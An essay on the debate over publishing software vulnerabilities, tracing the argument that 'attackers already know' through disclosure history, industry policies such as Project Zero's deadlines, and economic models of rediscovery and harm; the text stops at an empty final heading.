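# "Attackers already know it": an argument for publishing software vulnerabilities, and the evidence for and against it

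## Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and the ways of disclosing them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the system's owner did not permit, such as reading other people's mail or running commands on a stranger's server. An exploit is code, or a method, that uses the flaw. A patch is a change to the program that removes it. Security researchers have to decide what to do with the vulnerabilities they find. Since the 1990s many have published them, sometimes with working exploits. When critics accuse them of helping criminals, researchers often reply that attackers already know about the flaw and learn nothing from its publication, while the people who run the software learn that they need to protect themselves. The same reply now comes up in arguments about whether to publish dangerous capabilities of AI systems.

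### The life of one vulnerability

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a program that businesses run on their servers to receive large files from customers. A programmer reserves memory for a file name of 256 characters but forgets to check that the name a visitor sends will fit. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, and someone who chooses the extra characters carefully can make the server run commands. This very common kind of flaw is called a buffer overflow. The company ships the program, and within three years 40,000 servers run it.

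A researcher feeds a copy of the program malformed input until it crashes. She saves the input that crashed it as a reproducer, which is the input or steps that trigger a bug. Turning a crash into a break-in takes much more work. After two more weeks, she has a proof of concept, an exploit written to show that the vulnerability is real. It runs a harmless command on her test server about one time in three, and otherwise crashes the server.

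A criminal group found the same flaw independently four months before the researcher did. Such an overlap is called rediscovery or a collision. The group wrote an exploit that works nearly every time and uses it sparingly, against a few valuable targets. At this stage the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability with no available patch. The researcher has no way of learning that the group exists.

She reports the flaw to the company, and the two agree on a 90-day embargo, during which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret. On day 70 the company releases a patch, with a short notice and a CVE identifier, the number that databases and scanning tools use to track a public vulnerability.

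The patch fixes the product but not the 40,000 servers already running it. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, distinguishes a vulnerable product from its vulnerable instances, the copies that people run. The flaw remains, now as a one-day, on every server whose operator has not installed the patch. Other attackers compare the program before and after the patch to see what the company changed, which is called patch diffing, and a few of them soon have exploits too. Thirty days after the patch, the researcher publishes a full account with her proof of concept. Somebody makes it reliable, and somebody else builds it into a tool that scans the internet for the program and breaks into whatever it finds. Until then, only expert attackers, who can find vulnerabilities and write exploits themselves, could use the flaw. Now low-skill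 attackers, who depend on what others have made, can use it too. Mass exploitation begins, meaning largely automated attacks by many people on large numbers of systems. Most operators patch over the following weeks, but some never do, and their servers remain vulnerable until they scrap them.

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) names seven stages in the life of a vulnerability: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. The first three must come in that order, since each depends on the one before. Correction, publicity and scripting can come in any order. The paper defines scripting as any simplification that lets people with little skill exploit the flaw, including written instructions. CERT/CC preferred that a patch come out before the public notice and that nobody ever write a script, but they rarely saw such a case.

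Real patches often go through more steps to reach users than the invented one. A chip maker may fix a driver months before the phone makers who use it pass the fix on to their customers. Willis (2025), of Google's vulnerability-hunting team Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". As of 3 November, the fix times for 2026 on the team's public running list, *Reporting Transparency*, ranged from less than a day to 101 days. For most of the fixed flaws, the team could not say when a user's device was first protected.

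### The window of exposure

The standard picture in this debate is the "window of exposure", which the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier described in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier, 2000). The window opens with the flaw and closes as people install the patch. Schneier divided it into five phases: before anyone discovers the flaw, after discovery, after the announcement, after someone publishes an automatic attack tool, and after the patch. The phases can come in a different order, and a quick patch can prevent both the announcement and the tool. A year later, in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, Schneier (2001) redrew the window as a graph of danger against time, where the goal is to reduce the area under the curve.

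The height of the curve at any moment depends on how many people can exploit the flaw and how many systems remain open to it. Schneier gave no formula, but the simplest reading is that the two are multiplied. Some made-up numbers show how the effect of publishing then depends on how many attackers already have the exploit. If five groups can exploit the flaw in the file program, and the company, under no pressure, takes 200 days to patch it, the total is 5 × 40,000 × 200, or 40 million attacker-server-days. If the researcher instead publishes everything on the first day, the embarrassed company patches in 20 days, but 500 people can exploit the flaw in the meantime. The total is then 500 × 40,000 × 20, or 400 million, which is ten times as high. But if all 500 already have the exploit before she publishes, the total under secrecy is 4 billion, while the total with publication is still 400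 million. With these numbers, the break-even point is 50 attackers who already have the exploit.

This arithmetic ignores two things that matter: some attackers are more dangerous than others, and some servers remain vulnerable after the patch is released. Still, it shows why people who agree on the goal can disagree so stubbornly about the means. One side wants to limit the number of people who can exploit the flaw, and the other wants to shorten the time they have to do it. Schneier doubted that anyone could enforce either, because a researcher who keeps quiet cannot stop the next finder from publishing, and one who publishes cannot make the company write a patch or its customers install it.

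### What a finder can do

The researcher in the invented case had other choices. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* lists four broad ones, from no disclosure to full disclosure. A more useful list would divide these a little more finely and include sale, since criminals, militaries and governments all have uses for zero-days, according to RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*.

| The finder's choice | Who learns of the flaw | What attackers gain |
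|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nobody new | Nothing, though they keep whatever they find themselves |
| Sale | The buyer, and anyone the buyer tells | If the buyer is an attacker, often a working exploit |
| Private report, with no plan to publish | The maker, and perhaps its customers | Nothing until a patch appears, which they can then study |
| Coordinated disclosure | The maker first, the public once a patch is ready or a deadline has passed | The details, usually at a time when users can already protect themselves |
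| Full disclosure without an exploit | Everyone at once | The flaw and its location; they must still write the exploit |
| Full disclosure with an exploit | Everyone at once | All of it, including code that others can improve |

Limited disclosure, as CERT/CC calls it, falls between the last two choices and silence. The finder tells the public enough to take precautions but withholds the proof of concept and other technical details, to slow down anyone trying to write an exploit.

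Government agencies now recommend coordinated disclosure, but the term covers a range of practices, which differ mainly in who controls the publication date. Google Project Zero (2019) explains in its policy, last updated in 2025, that its researchers let makers set the timetable for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team now gives the maker 90 days to release a patch. If the patch arrives in time, the team allows users another 30 days to install it before publishing. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, apart from a short grace period and rare exceptions. By July 2025 it had published 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities before users had a patch.

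A long embargo does not necessarily make anybody safer, according to CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with American, British, Dutch and Japanese partners. Attackers may find the flaw on their own before it is disclosed, and a leak becomes more likely as more people learn about the flaw.

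### The argument and its premises

Set out in full, the case for publishing runs like this:

1. By the time a researcher publishes a vulnerability, attackers already have the knowledge that the publication contains.
2. People who already have the knowledge gain nothing from its publication.
3. Defenders do not have the knowledge, and can use it to protect themselves.
4. Therefore publication helps defenders and does not help attackers.

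In other words, the marginal risk of publishing, the harm it adds beyond what would have happened without it, is nil.

Hardly anyone disputes the argument for publishing when attackers clearly know of the flaw already. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises everyone in an embargo to end it immediately, and publish whatever advice they have, once there is evidence that attackers are using the flaw. Google cuts its disclosure deadline from 90 days to seven in that situation. People disagree about how often attackers already know of a flaw when no such evidence has been found.

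The second premise is very nearly a truism. But an attacker with a working exploit does learn from publication that the exploit will soon lose its value, and may decide to use it widely before it does.

Evidence for the third premise is mixed. Operators put off patching because it takes work, and according to CERT/CC's *Public Awareness*, knowing that a vulnerability exists is often the main reason they install a patch. Far fewer customers install a fix when the maker doesn't mention the flaw. But in all three cases from 1996 to 1999 that Arbaugh and colleagues studied, a patch had been available for at least a month before the first victims reported break-ins. Publication can help only the defenders who act on it, and these victims had not.

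A second argument for publishing, often made alongside this one and easily confused with it, is that publication embarrasses makers into fixing their products. Schneier relied heavily on it in 2001. This argument does not depend on any attacker knowing of the flaw, but it leaves open that publication may do harm, which the faster patches must outweigh, and only the claim that attackers already know rules out that harm.

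Project Zero relies on another version of the argument. Its reports usually cover one of several flaws that an attacker must chain together, and turning a report into a reliable attack takes much more work. The team argues that an attacker capable of that work could usually have built a similar chain from other flaws. In this version, attackers don't need to know the reported vulnerability already, as long as they have something equally good. That is plausible for well-funded groups and difficult targets, but much less so for flaws that are easy to exploit. Project Zero itself describes attackers who wait for such flaws, or for someone else's finished exploit to leak.

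### What attackers know, and how many of them know it

"Knowledge" in the first premise can mean knowing that a flaw exists somewhere in a product, knowing where it is and what triggers it, or knowing how to exploit it reliably. Older versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard method of rating severity, separated some of these kinds of knowledge. IBM's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)* lists confidence that a vulnerability exists and the availability of exploit code as separate measures.

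Since July 2025, Project Zero has been trying out early notices of the flaws it finds. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis maintains that this does not help attackers, since everyone assumes that complex software has flaws. That seems right for a single notice about a large product, but it may be slightly less so for the fourteen reports about Apple's image codecs that the team filed on 25 August 2026, which at least suggest where to look. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, worried instead that notices with no indication of severity could cause needless panic.

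The distance from locating a flaw to exploiting it reliably varies enormously. For a chain of flaws in a modern phone it may be months of expert work. For phf, a directory program that came with popular web servers in the 1990s, it was almost nothing: an attacker only had to request a suitably written web address. This creates an awkward problem for anyone who wants to publish a little and no more. Schneier observed that makers dismiss a vague report as unreal and a detailed one without code as theoretical. The evidence most likely to move a reluctant maker is thus also the most useful to an attacker. (He defended demonstration code all the same, while calling it irresponsible to distribute easy-to-use exploits.)

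The word "attackers" is similarly ambiguous. In the invented case, one criminal group had a reliable exploit for months, so it was true that attackers already knew, although nearly all other attackers did not. The history of phf illustrates the difference. Jennifer Myers posted the flaw to Bugtraq, a public mailing list, on 5 February 1996, and advisories explaining how to fix it followed within weeks. The first script to exploit it appeared in June. Reported break-ins stayed low until August, then rose sharply and continued until November 1998. The script could only download a server's password file, and in most reported incidents the attackers did only that, although the flaw allowed far more. Arbaugh and colleagues took this as a sign that the attackers were running the script without understanding it. The counts include only break-ins that victims chose to report, so many are missing,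 but the pattern suggests that many attackers did not use a very simple flaw, fully described in public, until someone gave them a tool.

Moreover, a researcher deciding whether to publish can seldom check even the weaker claim that some attacker knows about the vulnerability, because attackers have good reason to hide a working exploit. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* leaves the existence of a private exploit out of its list of events because outsiders nearly always infer it afterwards, once someone has published the exploit or a victim has noticed the attack.

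## How the argument arose and how disclosure practice changed

### Locks and rogues

The claim that wrongdoers already know is much older than computers. In 1851 A. C. Hobbs, an American locksmith, picked locks by Chubb and Bramah in London, including one that Bramah's firm had long displayed in its window as a public challenge. His success worried people who thought that open talk about weak locks would teach burglars their trade. The best-known reply comes from *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), a handbook by Hobbs and George Dodd, in a passage credited to its editor, Charles Tomlinson. Tomlinson wrote that rogues "already know much more than we can teach them", and that they knew a good deal about lockpicking long before locksmiths discussed it. He compared this with the exposure of how London dairymen adulterated milk. Timid readers had feared that it would teach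 fraud, he wrote, but the milkmen already knew the methods and only their customers learned anything.

The milk comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because anyone who sells milk can work out how to water it, whereas few people could open a Bramah lock. Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* prints an account of the same affair that is less favourable to the argument. According to this account, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, but very few people knew that, "fortunately for our safes and strong boxes". Hobbs then "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", or at least every one with the right tools and dexterity. If so, his famous demonstration spread the method to people who didn't know it, even though it was already in print. Neither passage gives any figures for burglaries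 before and after.

Hobbs's demonstration also prompted Bramah's firm to update the lock in its window. Price records that the lock was an old one without Bramah's later improvements, and that the firm fitted them before putting it back on show.

### Secret reports and public lists

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a software flaw quietly told the maker. After 1988 many told CERT (now CERT/CC), which checked the report, alerted the maker and published an advisory once a fix existed. According to Schneier, makers had no reason to hurry because nothing was published until there was a fix, and many flaws stayed open for years. Some makers threatened researchers who wanted to publish, or ran smear campaigns against them. Outsiders could not see how many reports CERT was holding. Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list on Windows security, said that people had long suspected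 CERT of warning only the makers about flaws, according to Government Technology's *CERT Crafts New Policy for Publishing Software Flaws*.

The Bugtraq mailing list, which started in 1993, let researchers publish vulnerabilities without going through CERT or the software makers. Administrators and attackers read the same posts at the same time. A second list, Full-Disclosure, followed in 2002. Fisher (2003), in *When to Shed Light*, described how publicity had by then drawn in less experienced and less disciplined people, some of whom published before a patch was ready or posted bulletins stolen from other researchers' computers.

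SecurityFocus published exploits on its site even while it was still trying to reach the software's maker. Its chief technology officer, Elias Levy, defended the practice to Government Technology in 2000 with two arguments. He said that makers call a flaw theoretical until somebody writes an exploit, and that most of the exploits on the site were already available through underground networks and popular Usenet newsgroups. The second argument is a strong form of the claim that attackers already know, since anyone could read a newsgroup, skilled or not. Levy gave no figures for it, and his company's service depended on its being true.

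### The quarrel over arming the unskilled

Marcus Ranum, who had built some of the first commercial firewalls, attacked full disclosure in a keynote at the Black Hat security conference in July 2000. He said it had created armies of would-be hackers and done nothing for security, and that many people looked for flaws only to announce them. (Critics later made the same complaint about arming the unskilled against Metasploit, a free kit of ready-made exploits.) *Script Kiddiez Suck*, his milder sequel, described his ideal outcome: the maker fixes the flaw, says nothing, watches for signs that somebody else has found it, and sends customers the patch only if attacks appear. That plan makes sense only if attackers usually do not know about the flaw and the maker can tell when they do.

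Weld Pond, a researcher with the hacker group L0pht, answered Ranum in *Do security holes demand full disclosure?*. He granted that keeping vulnerabilities secret would mean fewer "script kiddies" (low-skill attackers) defacing websites and knocking them offline. But he argued that expert attackers, and those rich enough to buy exploits from them, could then move through networks undisturbed, knowing that their exploits would keep working for many months. Both agreed that publication helps unskilled attackers, but they disagreed about which attackers do the serious damage, and neither measured that damage.

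The most famous attack on full disclosure came a year later, when Culp (2001), the manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, published *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. He wrote it after a run of worms, programs that copy themselves from one vulnerable machine to the next, and listed five: Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. Each one exploited a flaw for which step-by-step instructions had been widely published. The worms used the published techniques, and in some cases the same file names and identical exploit code.

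This was the closest either side came in these years to evidence of cause. The copied code shows where the worm writers got their knowledge, and people who copy a file name probably did not have a better version of their own. But someone might have written the worms anyway, and experts might already have been quietly using the flaws. Culp also pointed out that patches had been available long before the worms, in some cases for a year, which he took as proof that publishing exploits does not frighten users into patching. It also means that keeping quiet until a patch was ready would not have stopped these five worms. His case was against publishing exploit details at any time. He argued that administrators don't need them, just as nobody needs to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin.

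The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001) reported that large companies and security vendors liked Culp's essay and nearly everyone else panned it. Culp had compared publishing flaws to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Schneier answered that there really was a fire. In his reply that November, Schneier also objected that Culp's side assumed the researcher who publishes a flaw is always the first to find it. He said attackers had sometimes known of flaws for months or years before the maker did. He gave no examples, and his claim doesn't help someone judge whether attackers already know about a particular flaw.

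Schneier also believed that about eight years of full disclosure had done far more good than harm. He wrote that software makers now fixed flaws quickly and that far fewer flaws were coming to light through surprise attacks. If he was right, though, attackers were finding flaws before researchers less often, and the claim that attackers already know about them was becoming less true.

A systems administrator put the claim more bluntly in August 2003, writing to the Full-Disclosure list that "The hackers generally ALREADY KNOW these details" (Bennett, in *Vulnerability Disclosure Debate*). The administrator argued, much as Tomlinson had, that a locksmith who shows the public how to open a badly made lock does everyone a service. In *Full Disclosure of Vulnerabilities*, a list of arguments for and against, Vidstrom (2002) wrote more cautiously that the details "may already be in circulation"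 underground, in which case publishing reduces the attackers' advantage. Vidstrom also considered the objection that there might never have been an attack without publication. He answered that nobody can be sure, because the most dangerous attackers go unnoticed. That is true, but it makes the claim very hard to refute, because a flaw with no known attacks may have been exploited unnoticed or not at all.

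The thread that Bennett joined began with a statement from a small website whose staff said they had seen break-ins through a Windows flaw, known as RPC/DCOM, at least a month before anyone published anything about it. Matthew Murphy, who used to include exploit code in his own advisories but had stopped, asked how many readers were supposed to believe that, and whether the staff had told Microsoft at the time. The staff also noted that exploit code usually appears within days of an announcement, and took this as proof that others had known about the flaw all along. Murphy replied that anyone with a test machine can start writing an exploit minutes after reading the details. Code would appear quickly under either explanation, so its appearance doesn't show which is right. Murphy's own evidence was that Code Red, Nimda, Slammer and Spida had all spread through flaws with public exploit code.

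In a January 2001 column, *Full Disclosure?*, Heiser (2001) asked whether any research supported the idea that handing out high explosives reduces the number of bombings, and noted that neither side had tried to work out the costs and benefits as an economist would. Little had changed two years later. Opponents of disclosure told Fisher that attackers rarely if ever used flaws unknown to the security community, because so many known flaws remained unpatched. David Litchfield, a British researcher, answered that "the bad guys are looking for security bugs, too" and keep what they find to themselves. If Litchfield was right, his opponents would not have seen the attacks he had in mind. The opponents did have a recent example of an attack through a known flaw. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected hundreds of thousands of machines in under 15 minutes through a flaw for which Microsoft had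 released a patch six months before.

### The exchange of 2007

In January 2007 an American magazine for security managers published opposing pieces by Ranum and Schneier. Ranum thought disclosure had gone on long enough to be judged. In *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game*, Ranum (2007) wrote that after more than ten years of disclosure the rate of new vulnerabilities looked "pretty much a constant". He granted that software makers had spent huge sums on security, but argued that disclosure had produced little besides free marketing for those who practised it and a grey market in which researchers sold flaws to the highest bidder. However, a constant rate of discovery is poor evidence that disclosure failed, since it might equally mean that more people were searching through better software.

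In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier argued that the case for secrecy rests on two false assumptions: that hackers cannot find flaws on their own, and that companies will spend money fixing flaws nobody has heard of. On the first, he wrote only that hackers had "proven to be quite adept" at finding secret flaws. Most of the column is about the second.

David LeBlanc, a security specialist at Microsoft, argued in a company blog post, *Attackers, Vuln Finders and Exploits*, that both men were partly wrong. He agreed with Schneier that attackers knew of plenty of flaws that hadn't been made public. He thought the ones that researchers published were "a drop in the bucket", and doubted that anyone would be noticeably safer or less safe if every researcher took up a different job tomorrow. But he called it "hogwash" to conclude that because one person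 had found a flaw, everybody else would find it too. He wrote that people sometimes make the same discovery at about the same time, as with calculus, but more often they don't.

LeBlanc's position shows that "attackers already know it" can be false of a particular flaw even when attackers know many unpublished ones, because their private stock may hardly overlap with what researchers find. LeBlanc had seen many of Microsoft's unpublished flaws and could have given figures, but his post contains none beyond the remark that the company found "a LOT more" flaws internally than outsiders reported.

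### Publicity as a way of forcing repairs

In his 2007 column, Schneier argued mainly from companies' incentives. A flaw in a company's product hurts its customers far more than it hurts the company, so the company treats the flaw as a public-relations problem and ignores it while it stays secret. To get a patch, someone has to make that problem worse by publishing the flaw. Schneier acknowledged that publication usually informs attackers at the same time as everyone else.

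The early evidence for this argument was anecdotal. Weld Pond of L0pht knew researchers who never intended to go public, and software makers responded to them very differently than to him. L0pht published its findings, and Microsoft and Lotus had recently been fixing the flaws it reported within two weeks, though L0pht's fame may also have helped.

The argument has its own weak points. A 2006 post on a security blog, Shostack + Friends' *"Faux" Disclosure*, objected that makers respond to the threat of publication, so that carrying out the threat while a maker is working on a patch only hurts users. Schneier said much the same a few months later, with the warning that the threat works only as long as people sometimes carry it out. LeBlanc denied that makers needed any threat. Microsoft fixed flaws that nobody outside knew about, he wrote, and so did the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating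 system known for its security. He himself had gone public without a fix only once, after a maker assured him that buffer overflows could not be exploited on Windows. (That exception suits Schneier's case at least as well as his own.)

If LeBlanc was right about rediscovery and Schneier was right about companies, publishing a flaw would tell most attackers something new, but might still be worth it because patches would come faster. Even then, a researcher would have no reason to publish immediately, since setting a credible publication date would put nearly the same pressure on the maker and leave time to write the patch. In 2001 Schneier recommended giving a few weeks' notice, and he opposed any publication of hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems such as air traffic control.

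### Deadlines and the reasons for them

The pseudonymous researcher rain forest puppy (2000) made the first well-known attempt at disclosure rules in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, tired of hearing from software makers that nobody had given them a chance. Version 2.0 followed in October 2000, after some 400 suggestions from readers, and rain forest puppy described it as ["less stringent on timeframes, more stringent on communication"]. *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* gave a maker five working days to reply and required it to report progress at least every five days after that. The maker could have as long as it reasonably needed if it kept in touch, but could expect the flaw to be published if it stopped responding.

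CERT/CC changed its policy in the same month. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, told Bugtraq readers that from 9 October 2000 CERT/CC would publish every flaw reported to it 45 days after the report, whether or not a patch existed. It still refused to publish exploits, because it believed they harm many more people than they help. Allan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". CERT/CC's own reasons have little to do with what attackers know. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that researchers who see no responsible channel for publication feel forced to publish by themselves to coerce the software's maker. It adds that announcing a flaw immediately may not serve public safety when there is no sign that anyone is exploiting it.

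Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) combined the two arguments. Google accused software makers of using the word "responsible" to delay repairs, sometimes for years, while attackers with the same tools and methods as honest researchers "often rediscovered" the flaws. It gave no figures for how often this happened. It proposed an upper limit of 60 days for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software, and a much shorter deadline where there was evidence that attackers already knew about the flaw. In February 2015 it settled on 90 days.

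Microsoft dropped the word "responsible" that same July and asked everyone to say "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" instead. "This isn't a drastic departure at all," the head of its response centre told Computerworld, in *Drop 'responsible' from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges*. Microsoft still wanted researchers to wait for the patch, however long it took, but it now made an exception for flaws under attack. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) justifies the exception by describing attacks as "objectively observable by many independent sources". That makes them easier to check than a general claim about what attackers know. But somebody has to catch the attack first, and Google had just pointed to a growing number of cases in which attacks were discovered only after the maker had fixed the flaw or someone had disclosed it.

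In 2013, Google set a seven-day deadline under its existing exception for critical flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Within that time, the maker must issue a patch or at least some advice, such as switching off the affected service. After that, Google supports researchers who publish details. Google argued in *Disclosure timeline for vulnerabilities under active attack* (2013) that every further day of secrecy means more compromised computers.

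Here the big companies accept that attackers already know, but only after someone has caught them. Even then, it doesn't automatically follow that full details should be published, because the attackers who know may be a single group. The same post notes that zero-day attacks often have only a few targets, political activists among them. Publishing full details before there is a patch would inform all the other attackers. Google thought the danger to those few targets made speed more urgent. Microsoft was more cautious and wanted the public to hear mainly about "mitigations and workarounds", while technical details went first to firms that make protective software. *Microsoft Revises Policy on Reporting Security Flaws* (2010), in Visual Studio Magazine, attributes the quoted phrase to Microsoft's security manager Matt Thomlinson. Google has also made exceptions to its rule. Of the ten cases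 in which Google Project Zero reports extending a deadline, four were flaws already under attack, and three of those have extensions of 98 or 101 days.

For flaws with no known attacks, Project Zero defends its 90-day deadline partly on the ground that attackers find or acquire "many of the same vulnerabilities", although it admits that it cannot know this about any particular flaw. It has better evidence about how software makers respond. Of 1,927 flaws reported since February 2015, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. One maker responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These figures have no comparison group, and large software companies were spending more on security anyway. They still fit the argument about publicity well, but they are not evidence that attackers already knew about the flaws.

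In its 2025 trial of early notices, Project Zero uses publicity at the start of the 90 days instead of the end. Willis hopes that phone makers and other companies that depend on a supplier's code will start asking for the fix as soon as they see that a report exists. Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws, follows the same policy. In his sequel to the Black Hat keynote, Ranum had already proposed that a neutral body run a public website listing products with undisclosed flaws, the expected date of each fix, and a running score for each maker and researcher. RFPolicy called partial warnings futile, because other researchers were then just as likely to find the flaw and might not follow any rules. Project Zero's notices probably give someone looking for the flaw much less information than the alerts of 2000 did. They also expose Google to the same embarrassment as other companies,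 since five of the six overdue flaws on Project Zero's list on 3 November 2026 were in Android or Google's own Pixel phones.

The European Union later wrote the exception for known attacks into law. Since September 2026, Article 14 of its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. The warning goes to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a fuller notification must follow within 72 hours. Makers must also inform affected users, but they need not tell the general public at that stage. The 24-hour deadline does not apply to a flaw that nobody is known to be exploiting.

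## Models of when publication adds to harm

Heiser complained in 2001 that nobody had done an economic cost-benefit analysis of disclosure, but by 2004 several people had built models of the decision to disclose. The models make different recommendations, and they are more useful for showing what must be true of attackers for "they already know it" to be a good reason to publish.

### Publishing compared with saying nothing

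In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla imagined the first person to find a vulnerability in a widely used program. She can report it to the maker or tell nobody. Rescorla assumed that the patch and the public announcement come out together, so his question is whether even ordinary coordinated disclosure does more good than silence.

In Rescorla's model, if a researcher finds a flaw first and reports it, nobody attacks until the announcement. Break-ins then rise as attackers learn of the flaw, and fall as people install the patch or attackers lose interest. Rescorla called the harm from these break-ins the "cost of public exploitation". If an attacker finds the flaw first, he and a few associates use it secretly before the announcement, which adds a "cost of private exploitation". Eventually a defender notices, the maker issues a patch, and the public phase follows as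 before.

Reporting therefore brings the public cost for certain. Silence costs nothing if nobody else ever finds the flaw, and brings both costs if an attacker does. If *p* is the probability of rediscovery, reporting lowers the expected damage only when

*p* × (private cost + public cost) > public cost

If private exploitation does a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, *p* has to be above 80%. If *p* is only 10%, private exploitation has to do more than nine times as much damage. Rescorla thought it usually did less damage than public exploitation, because only a small share of attackers know the secret, even if they choose more valuable targets. He also assumed that every rediscovery is by an attacker, which favours disclosure, since another honest researcher might make the rediscovery instead.

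Rescorla had no direct count of rediscoveries, so he estimated *p* from the rate at which people find flaws. If people find a program's flaws more or less at random and there are few to find, they will gradually run out, and each year will bring fewer discoveries. If the number found each year stays level, the program must contain a very large number of flaws, and two people will hardly ever find the same one. Rescorla looked for a decline in discoveries among 1,678 vulnerabilities from ICAT, a database run by the US standards institute NIST. He found no clear decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or the two other systems he examined separately. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

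He acknowledged that pooling all the data exaggerates any decline, but even in the pooled data, finding half the flaws took years. (The paper gives this half-life as about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another; the fitted curve implies 2.8.) On that curve, any given flaw has about a 22% chance of being found within a year.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that people find flaws in random order. If researchers and attackers use the same tools and look in the same places, they will find the same flaws much more often than the number of flaws alone suggests. Rescorla granted that this assumption, unlike most of his others, biases the result against disclosure, and that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find. Others have since counted rediscoveries directly.

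Rescorla estimated *p*, the chance that someone else will find a given flaw, in two cases. If finders are not reducing the number of undiscovered flaws, *p* is close to zero, and each disclosure just adds a round of public attacks. If they are slowly reducing it, someone will eventually find every flaw, so *p* is 1 and disclosure seems clearly better. But Rescorla argued that people would rather suffer damage later than now, so he discounted future break-ins by 3% to 12% a year, as economists do with money. At the 3% rate, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more damage than discovery by a researcher, and at the 12% rate this threshold rises to 52%. He doubted that it did even 10% more, since attackers would probably leak the secret or get caught within about a month, while unpatched machines would stay exposed for much longer.

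The one-month estimate came from a post to the Full-Disclosure mailing list. A group that quietly used a flaw against valuable targets for a year could easily do 12% more damage, so if the pool of vulnerabilities really is shrinking, Rescorla's conclusion depends on how long attackers can keep a flaw secret.

His advice contradicts the claim that attackers already know. He accepted that publication has an immediate benefit when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. But he reasoned that if few flaws are ever rediscovered, it is unlikely that somebody has already found this one, so a researcher should act as if she were the first unless she has evidence to the contrary. However, *p* can vary from one flaw to another, and a researcher who finds a flaw in an afternoon with a common tool has some reason to suspect that somebody else found it before her.

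*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* derives a related condition from a game between software makers, their users and a hacker. Users decide whether an update is worth the trouble of installing, and the hacker decides whether to search for flaws. Disclosure can be the best policy only when searching for a zero-day takes the hacker little effort, so publication saves him little work.

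### When secrecy protects a system

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) explains why soldiers say that loose lips sink ships, while computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, used the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well stop the first trespasser, but it is much less useful against people who come back every night, see where others fell and tell their friends. How well secrecy works therefore depends on how often attackers try, whether they learn from each attempt, and whether they share what they learn.

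By that test, secrecy gives mass-market software little protection. Anyone can buy a copy, try repeated attacks on it at home and post the results, whereas an army attacking a walled city risks lives each time. Swire made an exception for surveillance, because an intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there. He would keep monitoring secret but leave the design of firewalls and packaged software open.

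Swire presented a later version to the Full-Disclosure list in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), and some readers thought he still gave secrecy too much credit. *Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) belongs to an exchange about his example of a program that freezes when attacked. Aitel had objected that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary and never needs more than one copy. Swire answered that this fails when the program runs only on somebody else's machine. The objection is good for the file-transfer program in the first section, which anyone can install, but weaker for a bank's internal system. Even for the file-transfer program, it shows only that an attacker could find the flaw with enough work, which he may not have done.

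Swire's later version, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Open source advocates assume that disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, while military planners assume the reverse. Swire called the case where both gain a lot "information sharing" and the case where neither does "the public domain". A new flaw in a program that thousands of companies run usually belongs under information sharing. That category doesn't show which effect is larger, so someone has to estimate both.

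Swire also compared the claim that attackers already know to the strong form of the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that share prices already reflect all information, private as well as public. He thought the open-source camp was making an equally strong assumption about attackers. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, replied that attackers need only enough information to break in, so the claim can hold without their knowing everything. Swire agreed that there was less reason to keep flaws secret to the extent that this was right. But Shostack pointed out that it is hard to know how well the underground market works. Private information moves a share price only when somebody trades on it, and an attacker with a valuable exploit may prefer not to trade.

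Swire's 2001 draft gives some reason to think that this market works badly. Security experts told him in interviews that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. A low-skill attacker following a script might not understand why a step failed, although an expert would quickly get around it. Swire concluded that there was often time to write a patch before announcing a flaw, and that researchers could describe a flaw in general terms without teaching most attackers how to use it. He called for systematic research to check what the interviews suggested.

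### The best deadline for a maker

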